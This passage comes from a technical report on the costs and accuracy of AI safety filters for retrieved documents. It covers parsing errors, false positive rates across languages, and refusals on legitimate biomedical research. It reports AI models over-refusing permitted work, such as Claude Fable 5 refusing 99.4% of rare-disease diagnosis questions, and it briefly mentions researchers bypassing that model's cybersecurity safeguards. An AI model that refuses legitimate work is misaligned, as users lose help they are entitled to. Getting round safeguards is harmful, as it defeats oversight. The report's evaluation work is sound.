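Suppose a literature search opens 30 scanned pages in English. A typical page in Rangapur and colleagues' paper came to about 1,300 tokens of text. With another 500 tokens of instructions per page, the guard would read 54,000 tokens, which would cost about 1.6 cents at the earlier price of $0.30 per million tokens.

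| | Basic text recognition | General vision model | Generative service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per page | 0.15 cents | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Parsing 30 pages | 4.5 cents | 30 cents | 90 cents |
| Classifying the text | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Filter's marginal cost if the main model needs the text | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Filter's marginal cost if the main model reads images | 6.1 cents | 32 cents | 92 cents |

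Parsing costs about 3 times as much as classification at the low price and 56 times as much at the high one. The filter would add about $1,600 to the cost of 100,000 such searches if it could reuse text that had already been parsed, and between $6,100 and $92,000 if it had to parse the files itself.

A busy operator can avoid most of this expense by running OCRia-1 itself. At the model's full speed and the assumed $6 an hour, parsing 30 pages would cost about half a cent, less than classifying them. But the GPU costs $144 a day even when idle, so it is cheaper than the $1.50 service only above about 3,200 such searches a day.

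A guard that accepts images would need no transcription. OCRia-1 converts a page into about 3,900 image tokens at the resolution used for its speed tests. At $0.30 per million tokens, a guard that did the same would read 30 pages for about 4 cents. The token premium would not apply, because the number of image tokens does not depend on the language.

Shrinking the images would save more money but make small print harder to read. When Rangapur and colleagues reduced a page from 1,240 image tokens to 532, their model's pass rate on long passages of tiny text fell from 92.3% to 36.9%. If the main model received the larger image, it could read text that the guard could not.

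### How parsing mistakes become filter mistakes

A filter cannot flag a passage that the parser left out, but the main model may still read that passage if it works from the original image. Such omissions can be hard to notice because the rest of the output looks normal. Rigal and colleagues found that one parser, dots.ocr, produced correct-looking text from colourful pages but skipped whole regions of print, probably because it had learned to ignore pictures.

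Other parsing mistakes keep the words but change their meaning. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a parser swapped two headers in a financial table, which put every figure under the wrong year. The table still scored above 0.99 out of 1 on two standard measures of accuracy. Parsers also confuse digits, move decimal points and flatten subscripts.

A filter that classifies pages only by subject would probably still work despite such errors, since most of the vocabulary survives. Like translation errors, they matter more for a filter meant to distinguish a usable protocol from a general discussion, and they could cause both false flags and missed hazards.

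### Why weak languages and weak formats compound

Let s be the share of hazardous pages whose dangerous passage survives parsing in readable form, and r the filter's recall on readable text. If the filter never flags a passage that the parser has lost or garbled, then:

recall on the original files = s × r

The figures below are illustrative:

| | Clean digital text | Old scans |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 × 0.80 = 78% | 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% |
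| A language the guard handles less well | 0.98 × 0.60 = 59% | 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% |

Even if scans were equally readable in both languages, recall in the bottom right cell would be only 42%. It is 30% in the table because text recognition is also worse in many of the languages that guards handle badly.

OCRia-1 is less accurate on old scans and on tables in some languages. On one general benchmark, it passed 48.9% of the checks on old scans and at least 81.4% in every other category. The other parsers in that comparison passed between 41.8% and 58.2% of the checks on old scans, so the problem is with the format rather than with one model. A single wrong phrase can fail a check, so the 48.9% figure does not mean that half the text was missing. On tables, OCRia-1 scored 0.70 to 0.77 in Arabic, Greek and Korean, and 0.86 to 0.90 in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

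Setiawan, Khishigsuren and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *MUDIDI* that language itself affects parsing accuracy. They tested parsers on scanned pages from 30 bilingual and multilingual dictionaries, most of them from the 19th and early 20th centuries, covering 20 scripts. The parsers transcribed the English, French and Russian text nearly perfectly but made more errors on less common scripts on the same pages, so poor scan quality alone cannot explain the difference.

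The choice of parser mattered a great deal:

| Type of parser | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialised text-recognition systems | 26% to 56% | 44% to 67% |
| Four proprietary general models | 5% to 7% | 12% to 15% |

Old dictionaries are harder to transcribe than most scientific papers. The reference transcriptions were also drafted by a Gemini model before experts corrected them, which may favour the two Gemini models in the second row. Still, the gap is large enough to affect a budget. A filter that searches for particular terms would miss many of them in text where about half the words are wrong.

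For rare scripts, the cheapest parser may therefore not save money in the end. If an operator has to use a general vision model at one cent a page, parsing 30 pages costs 30 cents instead of 4.5 cents. The actual price would probably be higher, because providers charge for each token a general model writes, so the token premium raises the cost of transcribing the text as well as classifying it.

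## Measuring false positives on non-English text

The budgets in the last two sections use one assumed false positive rate for every language. An operator has to measure the actual rates itself, because the studies below tested guards on prompts, replies, short statements or agent actions, not on retrieved documents. The studies do show how to design such a test and how much the rates can differ between languages.

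### A test on harmless documents

The basic test is to run the filter on harmless documents and count the flags. The documents' content has to match across languages. If the English documents are about botany and the Portuguese ones about virology, even a perfectly consistent filter will seem to have a higher false positive rate in Portuguese.

Translation solves this, but translated text differs from text that people write in their own language. A good test therefore uses four sets:

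| | Read in English | Read in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | Original | Translation |
| Written in Portuguese | Translation | Original |

If the filter flags a Portuguese thesis but not its English translation, the language is the likely cause. If it flags both versions, the likely cause is the content. If it passes texts translated into Portuguese but flags texts originally written in Portuguese, the originals contain something that the translations lack.

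The procedure is then:

1. Collect harmless documents in both languages on the subjects that users search for, such as journal articles, theses and government bulletins.
2. Translate each set into the other language and have a native reader check a sample.
3. Run the filter on all four sets as clean text, with the threshold it uses for English. Scans should come later, because parsing errors could look like an effect of language.
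4. Run it again after a trivial change, such as an extra space, to measure random variation.
5. Have someone who reads the language review every flagged document, in case it is hazardous after all.
6. Choose a separate threshold for each language, and repeat the test on documents that played no part in the choice.

Step 2 is hard to automate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its guard for user prompts, describes problems with using language models to translate the guard's training data. One model wrote a refusal in Swahili, which a check for English refusals accepted as a translation. An automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts that a manual review found accurate.

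Step 4 matters because some guards give inconsistent verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that one open guard model changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing of the user's request changed. For that guard, a difference of that size between two languages would not be evidence that language affected the verdicts.

### How many documents the test needs

If a filter's false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags in n harmless documents is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. Zero flags in about 3,000 harmless documents therefore supports a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.05% takes about 6,000 documents with no flags.

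If one document in 3,000 is flagged, the upper limit on the false positive rate rises to 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% takes about 4,700 documents in total, with no further flags. A filter with a true rate of 0.05% will flag at least one document in 3,000 78% of the time, so a test of that size that allows no flags will usually reject a filter whose true rate is well below 0.1%.

Comparing two languages takes more documents than checking one against a limit. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each language is roughly:

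n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 4,700 documents per language. Parallel documents can reduce this number. If the filter flags the second-language version of every document it flags in English, plus some others, about 1,600 pairs are enough. If it never flags both versions of the same document, the number is still about 4,700.

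When many languages are tested at once, some will look worse than others by chance, even if the true error rate is the same in all of them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 cases per language, the best and worst languages were 9.2 percentage points apart on average. Chance also produces misleading gaps at lower rates. With 4,700 documents in each of ten languages and a true false positive rate of 0.5% everywhere, the best and worst would typically differ by about 15 flags. If the counts were 16 and 31, for instance, one language would appear to have nearly twice the false positive rate of the other.

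Sabadin and colleagues recommend repeatedly shuffling the results among the languages to see how large a gap chance alone produces, and reporting the observed gap next to the chance gap. Similar documents, such as a hundred abstracts from one influenza laboratory, should stay together in the shuffle because the filter tends to treat them alike.

Nearly all documents in a random sample of ordinary papers are harmless, so a reviewer only has to read the ones the filter flags. If it flags 1% of 4,700 documents, the reviewer reads 47. At the five minutes per document and $60 an hour assumed earlier, the review costs about $235 per language, excluding translation and computing.

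### When only the user's request changes language

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) is the most carefully controlled study of how language affects guard verdicts. It tests guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe, based on the user's request and the agent's actions so far. Its benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 agent steps from banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, of which 868 are safe and 352 are unsafe.

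The researchers translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's earlier steps, the tool outputs, the proposed action and the correct label stayed the same, so a changed verdict had to come from the translated request or from random variation. To measure random variation, they altered the spacing in the English requests and ran the commercially hosted guards three times. They also reworded the English requests in six ways to separate the effect of language from the effect of wording.

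The table shows how the false positive rate changed, in percentage points, for some of the 19 guards:

| Language of the request | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | Qwen 3.8 (27B) | Gemma 4 (12B) | TS-Guard (7.6B) | ShieldAgent (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.0 | −0.1 | +4.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 | +3.6 | −7.6 |
| French | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +1.0 | −5.4 |
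| Turkish | 0.0 | +0.5 | +4.1 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +2.8 | −3.8 |
| Swahili | 0.0 | not tested | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −2.2 | −5.3 |
| Amharic | 0.0 | not tested | +5.0 | +0.2 | +2.8 | +1.8 | −3.8 |

Frontier models' results changed by about a point at most. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, by up to 5 points. Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was 7.4 points, in a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model when the request was in Amharic. Size is only a rough guide, as TS-Guard and ShieldAgent show. Both belong to a group of four guards built specifically to judge agents, and this group changed its verdicts more than any other. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

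The effect of language on some individual requests is much larger than the averages. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps in a task about finding a hotel in Paris when the request was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. The benchmark has only 58 different requests, so a few of them can account for much of a guard's average. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also caution that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

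The study did not test retrieved documents in other languages, since the text the agent read was not translated. The guards were also not screening for hazardous science. In English, most of the open models blocked 26% to 37% of harmless steps, hundreds of times the false positive rate that a retrieval filter needs.

For a retrieval filter, the result matters mainly if the filter reads the user's question along with the page. The question can help the filter classify a borderline page, but a question in Turkish might also change the verdict on an English article. This can't happen if the filter reads only the page. An operator can check whether the question is worth including by running the filter with and without it. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard in the study, all 3,660 verdicts on the original English version were the same either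 way.

### False positive rates of current multilingual guards

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives false positive rates by language group for two versions of a guard that screens user prompts. The test set, PolyGuardPrompts, covers 17 languages and consists mostly of human-checked machine translations from English. It comes from the developers of PolyGuard, another multilingual guard.

| Language | Harmless prompts flagged, 0.8B version | Harmless prompts flagged, 4B version | Harmful prompts missed, 4B version |
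|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten European languages | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The report labels the last two rows "Southeast Asian" and "Indic", but the only languages tested from those groups are Thai and Hindi, respectively. It also compares all the groups with English rates of 4.3% and 2.4% from outside this table, which makes the guard look several times worse in every other language. On the same test, the guard does about as well in most other languages as in English, or better, but its rates for Hindi and Thai are roughly three to four times the English rate.

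An earlier version of the guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger because its developers had translated only harmful examples into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem.

The cause of the remaining errors in Hindi and Thai is still unclear. The developers attribute them partly to training data with too few harmful examples in those language groups. But by their own figures, harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard does much better.

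*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more guards, on prompts and replies in 13 language settings, but it gives false positive rates only as averages over all 13. The prompts are about breaking or following each jurisdiction's AI rules. In the harder version, harmful requests look like routine office work, and harmless ones mention forbidden practices for a legitimate purpose.

| Guard | Basic prompts: harmless flagged | Basic prompts: recall | Harder prompts: harmless flagged | Harder prompts: recall |
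|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 46% | 45% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6% | 44% | 0% | 4% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 22% | 67% | 2% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 27% | 94% | 0% | 72% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 6% | 99% | 19% | 97% |

A false positive rate is informative only alongside recall. Qwen3Guard flagged almost no harmless prompts in the harder set because it flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged harmful and harmless prompts equally often, which is no better than chance. The comparison favors BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built themselves and trained on prompts based on the same rules as the test. BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each prompt.

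Most of the false positive rates in these two tables are far above the 0.05% to 0.5% in the earlier examples because the test prompts are deliberately difficult. None of these rates can be used to predict how often a filter would flag ordinary research papers. The differences between languages are more informative, and a guard that flags 61% of harmless Hindi prompts needs to be tested on documents before anyone uses it on Hindi pages.

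### What translated test sets miss

Zhao and colleagues argue that translated test sets lose local expressions and culture, and cover only the risks that the English version's writers thought of. They therefore generated their prompts directly in each language, starting from 17 laws, bills and guidelines.

Guards did much worse on BabelSafe. For example, PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 on the translated prompts of PolyGuardPrompts but 0.71 on BabelSafe's basic prompts and 0.34 on its harder ones. BabelSafe also covers different subjects, so the gap does not prove that translation hides errors. Its prompts are not quite native text either, because language models wrote them. Native speakers of each language agreed with the labels on a sample 81.6% of the time.

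The evidence on script is clearer. The translators for *HaloGuard 1.0* were told to write Hindi only in the standard Devanagari script, so a test set made that way contains no romanized Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues tested romanized Hindi statements that express hatred without slurs or profanity. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 77% of them, compared with 9% in English.

Translation models also tend to produce tidy, formal prose. A translated set of research documents would probably lack the local names of diseases and farm chemicals, references to national regulations, and the English terms that scientists mix into their own language. Any of these could raise or lower a filter's score. Operators can at least collect real theses and bulletins, whereas developers of prompt benchmarks often have to invent their material.

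### How one threshold can fail two languages in opposite ways

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The harmless cases resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it in order to object to it. The hateful cases contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Each cell below gives the share of harmless cases flagged, followed by the share of hateful cases missed:

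| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| French | 42% / 54% | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Portuguese | 58% / 25% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi (romanized) | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The toxicity classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags it at 0.5. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With this threshold for both languages, it flagged more harmless statements in Portuguese and missed more than twice as much hate in French as in Portuguese. A platform that removes whatever the classifier flags would silence Portuguese speakers more often and give French speakers less protection. Across the eleven languages, the more harmless cases the classifier flagged, the fewer hateful ones it tended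 to miss.

PolyGuard flagged the most harmless cases in Arabic, where it also missed more hate than in any other language except romanized Hindi. Qwen3Guard performed worst in romanized Hindi but flagged the fewest harmless cases there, so reporting only false positives would make that language look like its best.

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so testing them on hate speech goes beyond their intended task. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because all three are connected to a company that sells an alternative approach to moderation, though they did not test its products. The underlying problem is still likely to affect retrieval filters, since they also compare a score with a threshold.

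### Weaker protection and less useful answers

PolyGuard's results in Arabic resemble an effect of safety training on the main model. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how much less helpful models become when trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, in English and five other languages. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. The "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons that the modified copy won.

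In a subsample covering three of the models, the loss of usefulness was about 32% in English, 36% in Chinese, 41% in Thai and 44% in Korean. Yoon and colleagues also measured how much the safety training reduced harmful answers. Most of the non-English results showed what they call a double penalty, meaning less protection than in English and a greater loss of usefulness. Refusals explained most of the loss only on the hardest questions. On the others, the safety-trained models usually answered, but with less practical detail.

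The pattern does not hold in the Qwen3 family, where results were worst in English, apparently because the safety training had less effect in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by training two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with safety data and one without.

This study measured the effects of training on a model's own answers, so it does not show how often a separate filter would withhold a harmless page. But it found that a language can have many false alarms and still be poorly protected. An operator who finds a high false positive rate in one language should therefore check recall there before deciding that the filter is too strict.

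### When a separate threshold for each language helps

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest separate thresholds as a possible remedy for guards that block too much in some languages, but neither they nor the other studies here tested them. The likely effect depends on how well the guard separates hazardous from harmless documents in each language. A new threshold corrects the error if the guard separates them well but gives all documents scores that are too high or too low. If the scores of the two groups overlap, a new threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

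The table below illustrates this with a simple model in which the scores of harmless and hazardous pages each follow a bell curve of the same width. The English threshold gives 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The last column shows the recall for each language when its own threshold is set to give the same false positive rate.

| Scores compared with English | False positive rate, English threshold | Recall, English threshold | Recall, own threshold |
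|---|---|---|---|
| All scores higher | 0.5% | 94% | 80% |
| All scores lower | 0.003% | 55% | 80% |
| Only harmless pages score higher | 0.5% | 80% | 55% |
| Harmless pages score higher, hazardous pages lower | 0.5% | 60% | 32% |

With a separate threshold, the filter performs as well on the languages in the first two rows as it does on English. In the second row, the separate threshold also catches hazards that the English threshold missed, but it adds a few false positives. In the last two rows, removing the extra false positives lowers recall by 25 to 28 points.

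An operator cannot distinguish these cases by the false positive rate alone, since it is 0.5% in three of the four rows. The operator also needs hazardous test documents in each language to measure recall. With 200 of them, a measured recall of 80% is accurate to within about 6 points. These documents are scarce and need secure storage, so measuring recall is likely to be harder than measuring false positives.

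Very low false positive rates are also difficult to set precisely. At a target of 0.05%, only one or two documents in a sample of 3,000 should score above the threshold. In a sample of 20,000, about ten should, and the true rate could still be roughly half or twice the target. For languages with little text available, 0.5% may be a more realistic target.

The operator also needs a guard that produces a usable score, and some give only a verdict or a few levels. Qwen3Guard has a middle level called "controversial", and when Sabadin and colleagues counted that level as a flag, the small version flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten of the eleven languages. A system with separate thresholds must also identify the language of each page and have a rule for mixed pages, such as a Portuguese article with an English abstract.

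HaloGuard's 4B version flagged 61% of harmless Hindi prompts and caught 91% of harmful ones. Under the same bell-curve model, a separate Hindi threshold high enough to match the 16% false positive rate in English would reduce recall to about 52%. Doing the same for Thai would reduce recall from 88% to about 55%. These estimates are rough, but both languages resemble the last row of the table, where the guard itself needs to improve.

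## Measuring false positives on legitimate scientific work

A filter can work well on ordinary Portuguese text and still withhold a large share of Portuguese papers on virology, so operators need false positive rates by scientific field as well as by language. Rates by field are harder to measure because experts disagree about which documents a filter should withhold. The studies below all tested models together with whatever checks the provider runs on prompts and replies, and none tested a filter on retrieved documents.

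### Why harmless and dangerous texts look alike

Research that protects people from a hazard uses the vocabulary of that hazard, and often the methods someone would use to cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A paper on either subject would name a dangerous organism or toxin and describe how to handle it.

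Data files may contain no words that reveal their subject. A protein sequence is a string of letters whether the protein is a yeast enzyme or a toxin, so a classifier trained on prose has little basis for telling them apart.

Intent is also harder to infer from a document than from a conversation. A user's wording and earlier messages give some evidence of what the user wants, but a published paper shows at most its author's purpose, which is nearly always legitimate, and nothing about the reader's. A retrieval filter therefore has to classify a text by what it would enable someone to do. It will treat a page the same way for a vaccine researcher and an attacker unless the system offers trusted access, meaning looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

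### Errors, safety margins and deliberate blocks

A filter can withhold a legitimate paper for three different reasons:

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The rules allow a paper on poultry vaccination, but the classifier misjudges it | Better training data or a better model |
| Safety margin | The paper is very probably harmless, but the operator blocks doubtful cases to avoid missing hazards | A more accurate classifier, which permits a narrower margin |
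| Deliberate block | The rules class a virology protocol as dual-use | Different rules, or trusted access |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gives its classifiers a safety margin by setting them to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. As a result, fewer harmful requests get through, and a user who finds a minor way around the classifier usually reaches only low-risk material.

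A reported false positive rate can change several-fold depending on which flagged documents count as false positives. Suppose a filter reads 3,000 methods sections from virology papers and flags 60, of which experts judge 5 hazardous, 40 dual-use and 15 harmless. The operator counts only the 15 harmless sections and reports a false positive rate of 0.5%. Virologists also count the 40 dual-use sections as legitimate work, which raises the rate to 1.8%. Both figures are correct, so a false positive rate means little without the rules that define a harmless document. Even the experts cannot tell which of the 15 were errors and which the operator meant to flag as a safety margin.

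### Claude Fable 5: a wide filter, later narrowed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that check requests and replies. When a classifier fires, a less capable model normally answers instead. At launch, Anthropic set this fallback to apply to most requests about biology and chemistry.

The company said it went beyond its earlier, narrow filter for bioweapons because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. It expected many false positives, but calculated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Across all subjects, fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions, but this average is a poor guide to how often biologists encountered them.

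Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier did little to keep this particular capability from attackers.

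**Medical questions.** In July, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, published an independent test on eight sets of medical questions. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of six of them:

| Test | What it asks | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Interpret images of tissue | 41.5% |
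| PubMedQA | Answer a question about a research abstract | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exam questions with images | 8.0% |

Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the four text tests.

PubMedQA resembles retrieval more than the other tests do because each question comes with an abstract. The classifier may have reacted to the question, the abstract or the model's answer, so 20% is not a measured rate for abstracts. If a retrieval filter withheld 20% of abstracts, a search that returned 30 would lose six on average.

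Basic science caused more trouble than clinical practice. Of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3% came from the preclinical part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. On RareBench, Okonkwo and colleagues removed the opening description of the model as a clinical assistant and tried the refused cases again. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of 1,115. It refused 99.7% of the cases from one source, which mostly covers severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but 48.8% of those from another. (The paper attributes these two rates to the original prompt, but the rates for all the sources add up to the total for the second run.)

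Okonkwo and colleagues could not reconcile these refusals with a classifier aimed at dual-use research. The refusals are less surprising given that, according to the launch announcement, most biology requests would trigger a fallback to a weaker model. The refusals on basic science seem to reflect a very wide safety margin, but that does not explain why questions about almost every rare disease were refused. The researchers asked each question once, through an interface that blocked requests instead of passing them to the weaker model, which should have answered in Anthropic's own apps.

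Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. It checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. On August 7, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

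If the 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, at most about 15% of the original ones concerned material that the new classifier still blocks. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applies the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On either reading, patients, students and clinicians gained most, and virologists may have noticed no change.

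Fable 5.1 also had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for vulnerabilities but not exploit them. According to a second Anthropic document, the classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, another current Anthropic model, because the company chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

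A new rule and a better classifier both reduce the number of flags. An operator can separate their effects by running the old and new versions on the same labelled documents and counting the changed verdicts in each class.

### Harmless and pathogen-linked versions of the same task

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, compared how 19 models respond when only the biological target of a request changes. They wrote 47 tasks, most of them in protein design, and made three versions of each:

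- The harmless version concerns a human protein with no known security risk.
- The borderline version concerns a protein from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list.
- The dual-use version concerns a toxin, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

All three versions are requests for legitimate research. Another 15 prompts are openly aimed at making something more harmful and have no defensive or medical purpose. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each model. They used three language models from other companies to judge the answers to the main tasks, and a simple search for refusal phrases to classify the answers to the 15 harmful prompts.

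Across all models, the refusal rate was 20.0% for harmless versions of the prompts, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones. Overall refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

Refusals depended on the type of task as well as the target. For harmless human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of structure-prediction tasks, 25.0% of protocol-design tasks and 83.6% of enzyme-design tasks.

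Models may refuse coding tasks less often or more often than other tasks. For borderline pathogens, the Claude models refused 35% of requests to write analysis scripts but 100% of every other type of task. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting tasks across all three versions but only 57% of structure-prediction tasks. A false positive rate measured on prose therefore cannot be used as the rate for code.

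Nearly all the Claude refusals cited a safety policy in similar words, which suggests that a separate filter produced them. The refusals also hardly depended on how the system prompt described the user or the assistant. On a subset of tasks, Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts, including one that presented the user as an accredited biomedical researcher. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across these prompts for the two Claude models tested, and by 27 to 87 points for the three other models.

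### What Youden's J adds to a refusal rate

A refusal rate combines correct refusals with false positives, so a model that refuses everything looks extremely safe. Youden's J separates the two:

J = recall − false positive rate

A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that flags hazardous and harmless items equally often scores 0, and one that flags harmless items more often scores below 0. Weidener and colleagues treated each refusal as a flag and calculated J in two ways, first counting the dual-use tasks as the hazardous ones and then the 15 openly harmful prompts:

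| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J for dual-use | J for openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
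| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything and Mistral Large 3 almost nothing, yet both have a J near zero because neither distinguishes much between harmless and dangerous tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91% of tasks overall, up from 75% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use task, so the higher refusal rate could not improve recall on those tasks, and J fell by about two thirds.

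Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the best or the worst in the table, depending on whether a system should refuse legitimate dual-use research. An operator has to decide that first and label the test items accordingly, because J cannot be used to decide it.

J also doesn't account for the base rate, which matters a great deal for retrieval. The filter in the first section's example, with 80% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate, has a J of 0.80. A filter with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a J of 0.90. On a million pages with 10 hazardous ones, the second filter catches one or two more hazards but withholds 50,000 harmless pages instead of 500. At that base rate, choosing the filter with the higher J means treating one missed hazard as equal to about 100,000 harmless pages withheld. Some operators might accept that trade-off for the most dangerous material, but they should know they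 are making it. J is more useful for checking whether a filter can tell hazardous pages from harmless ones at all than for choosing a threshold.

### When routine work triggers more refusals than hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks, most of them with attached files such as sequences, protein structures or datasets. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine analyses, each tied to a published work, and 46 are invented scenarios in which a hazard is hidden in the attached data. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might.

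The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards, which would give it a negative J. The gap widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3.

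Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model examined the files. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards (correlation 0.91). Both results suggest that the filters reacted mainly to words in the request. The routine tasks contained terms such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones were written to avoid obvious warning signs.

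This comparison is deliberately hard on filters. Wintermute and colleagues do not regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe, and a strict operator might want to refuse some. Recall on an invented hazard written to avoid suspicion is also a poor estimate of recall on ordinary hazardous documents. The result is still important for choosing which file formats to cover, because a filter that reads only prose can have a high false positive rate on papers about toxins and still miss a hazard in a data file. The published results do not break refusals down by file type, so they can't show which formats are worst.

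### Building a test set of harmless documents

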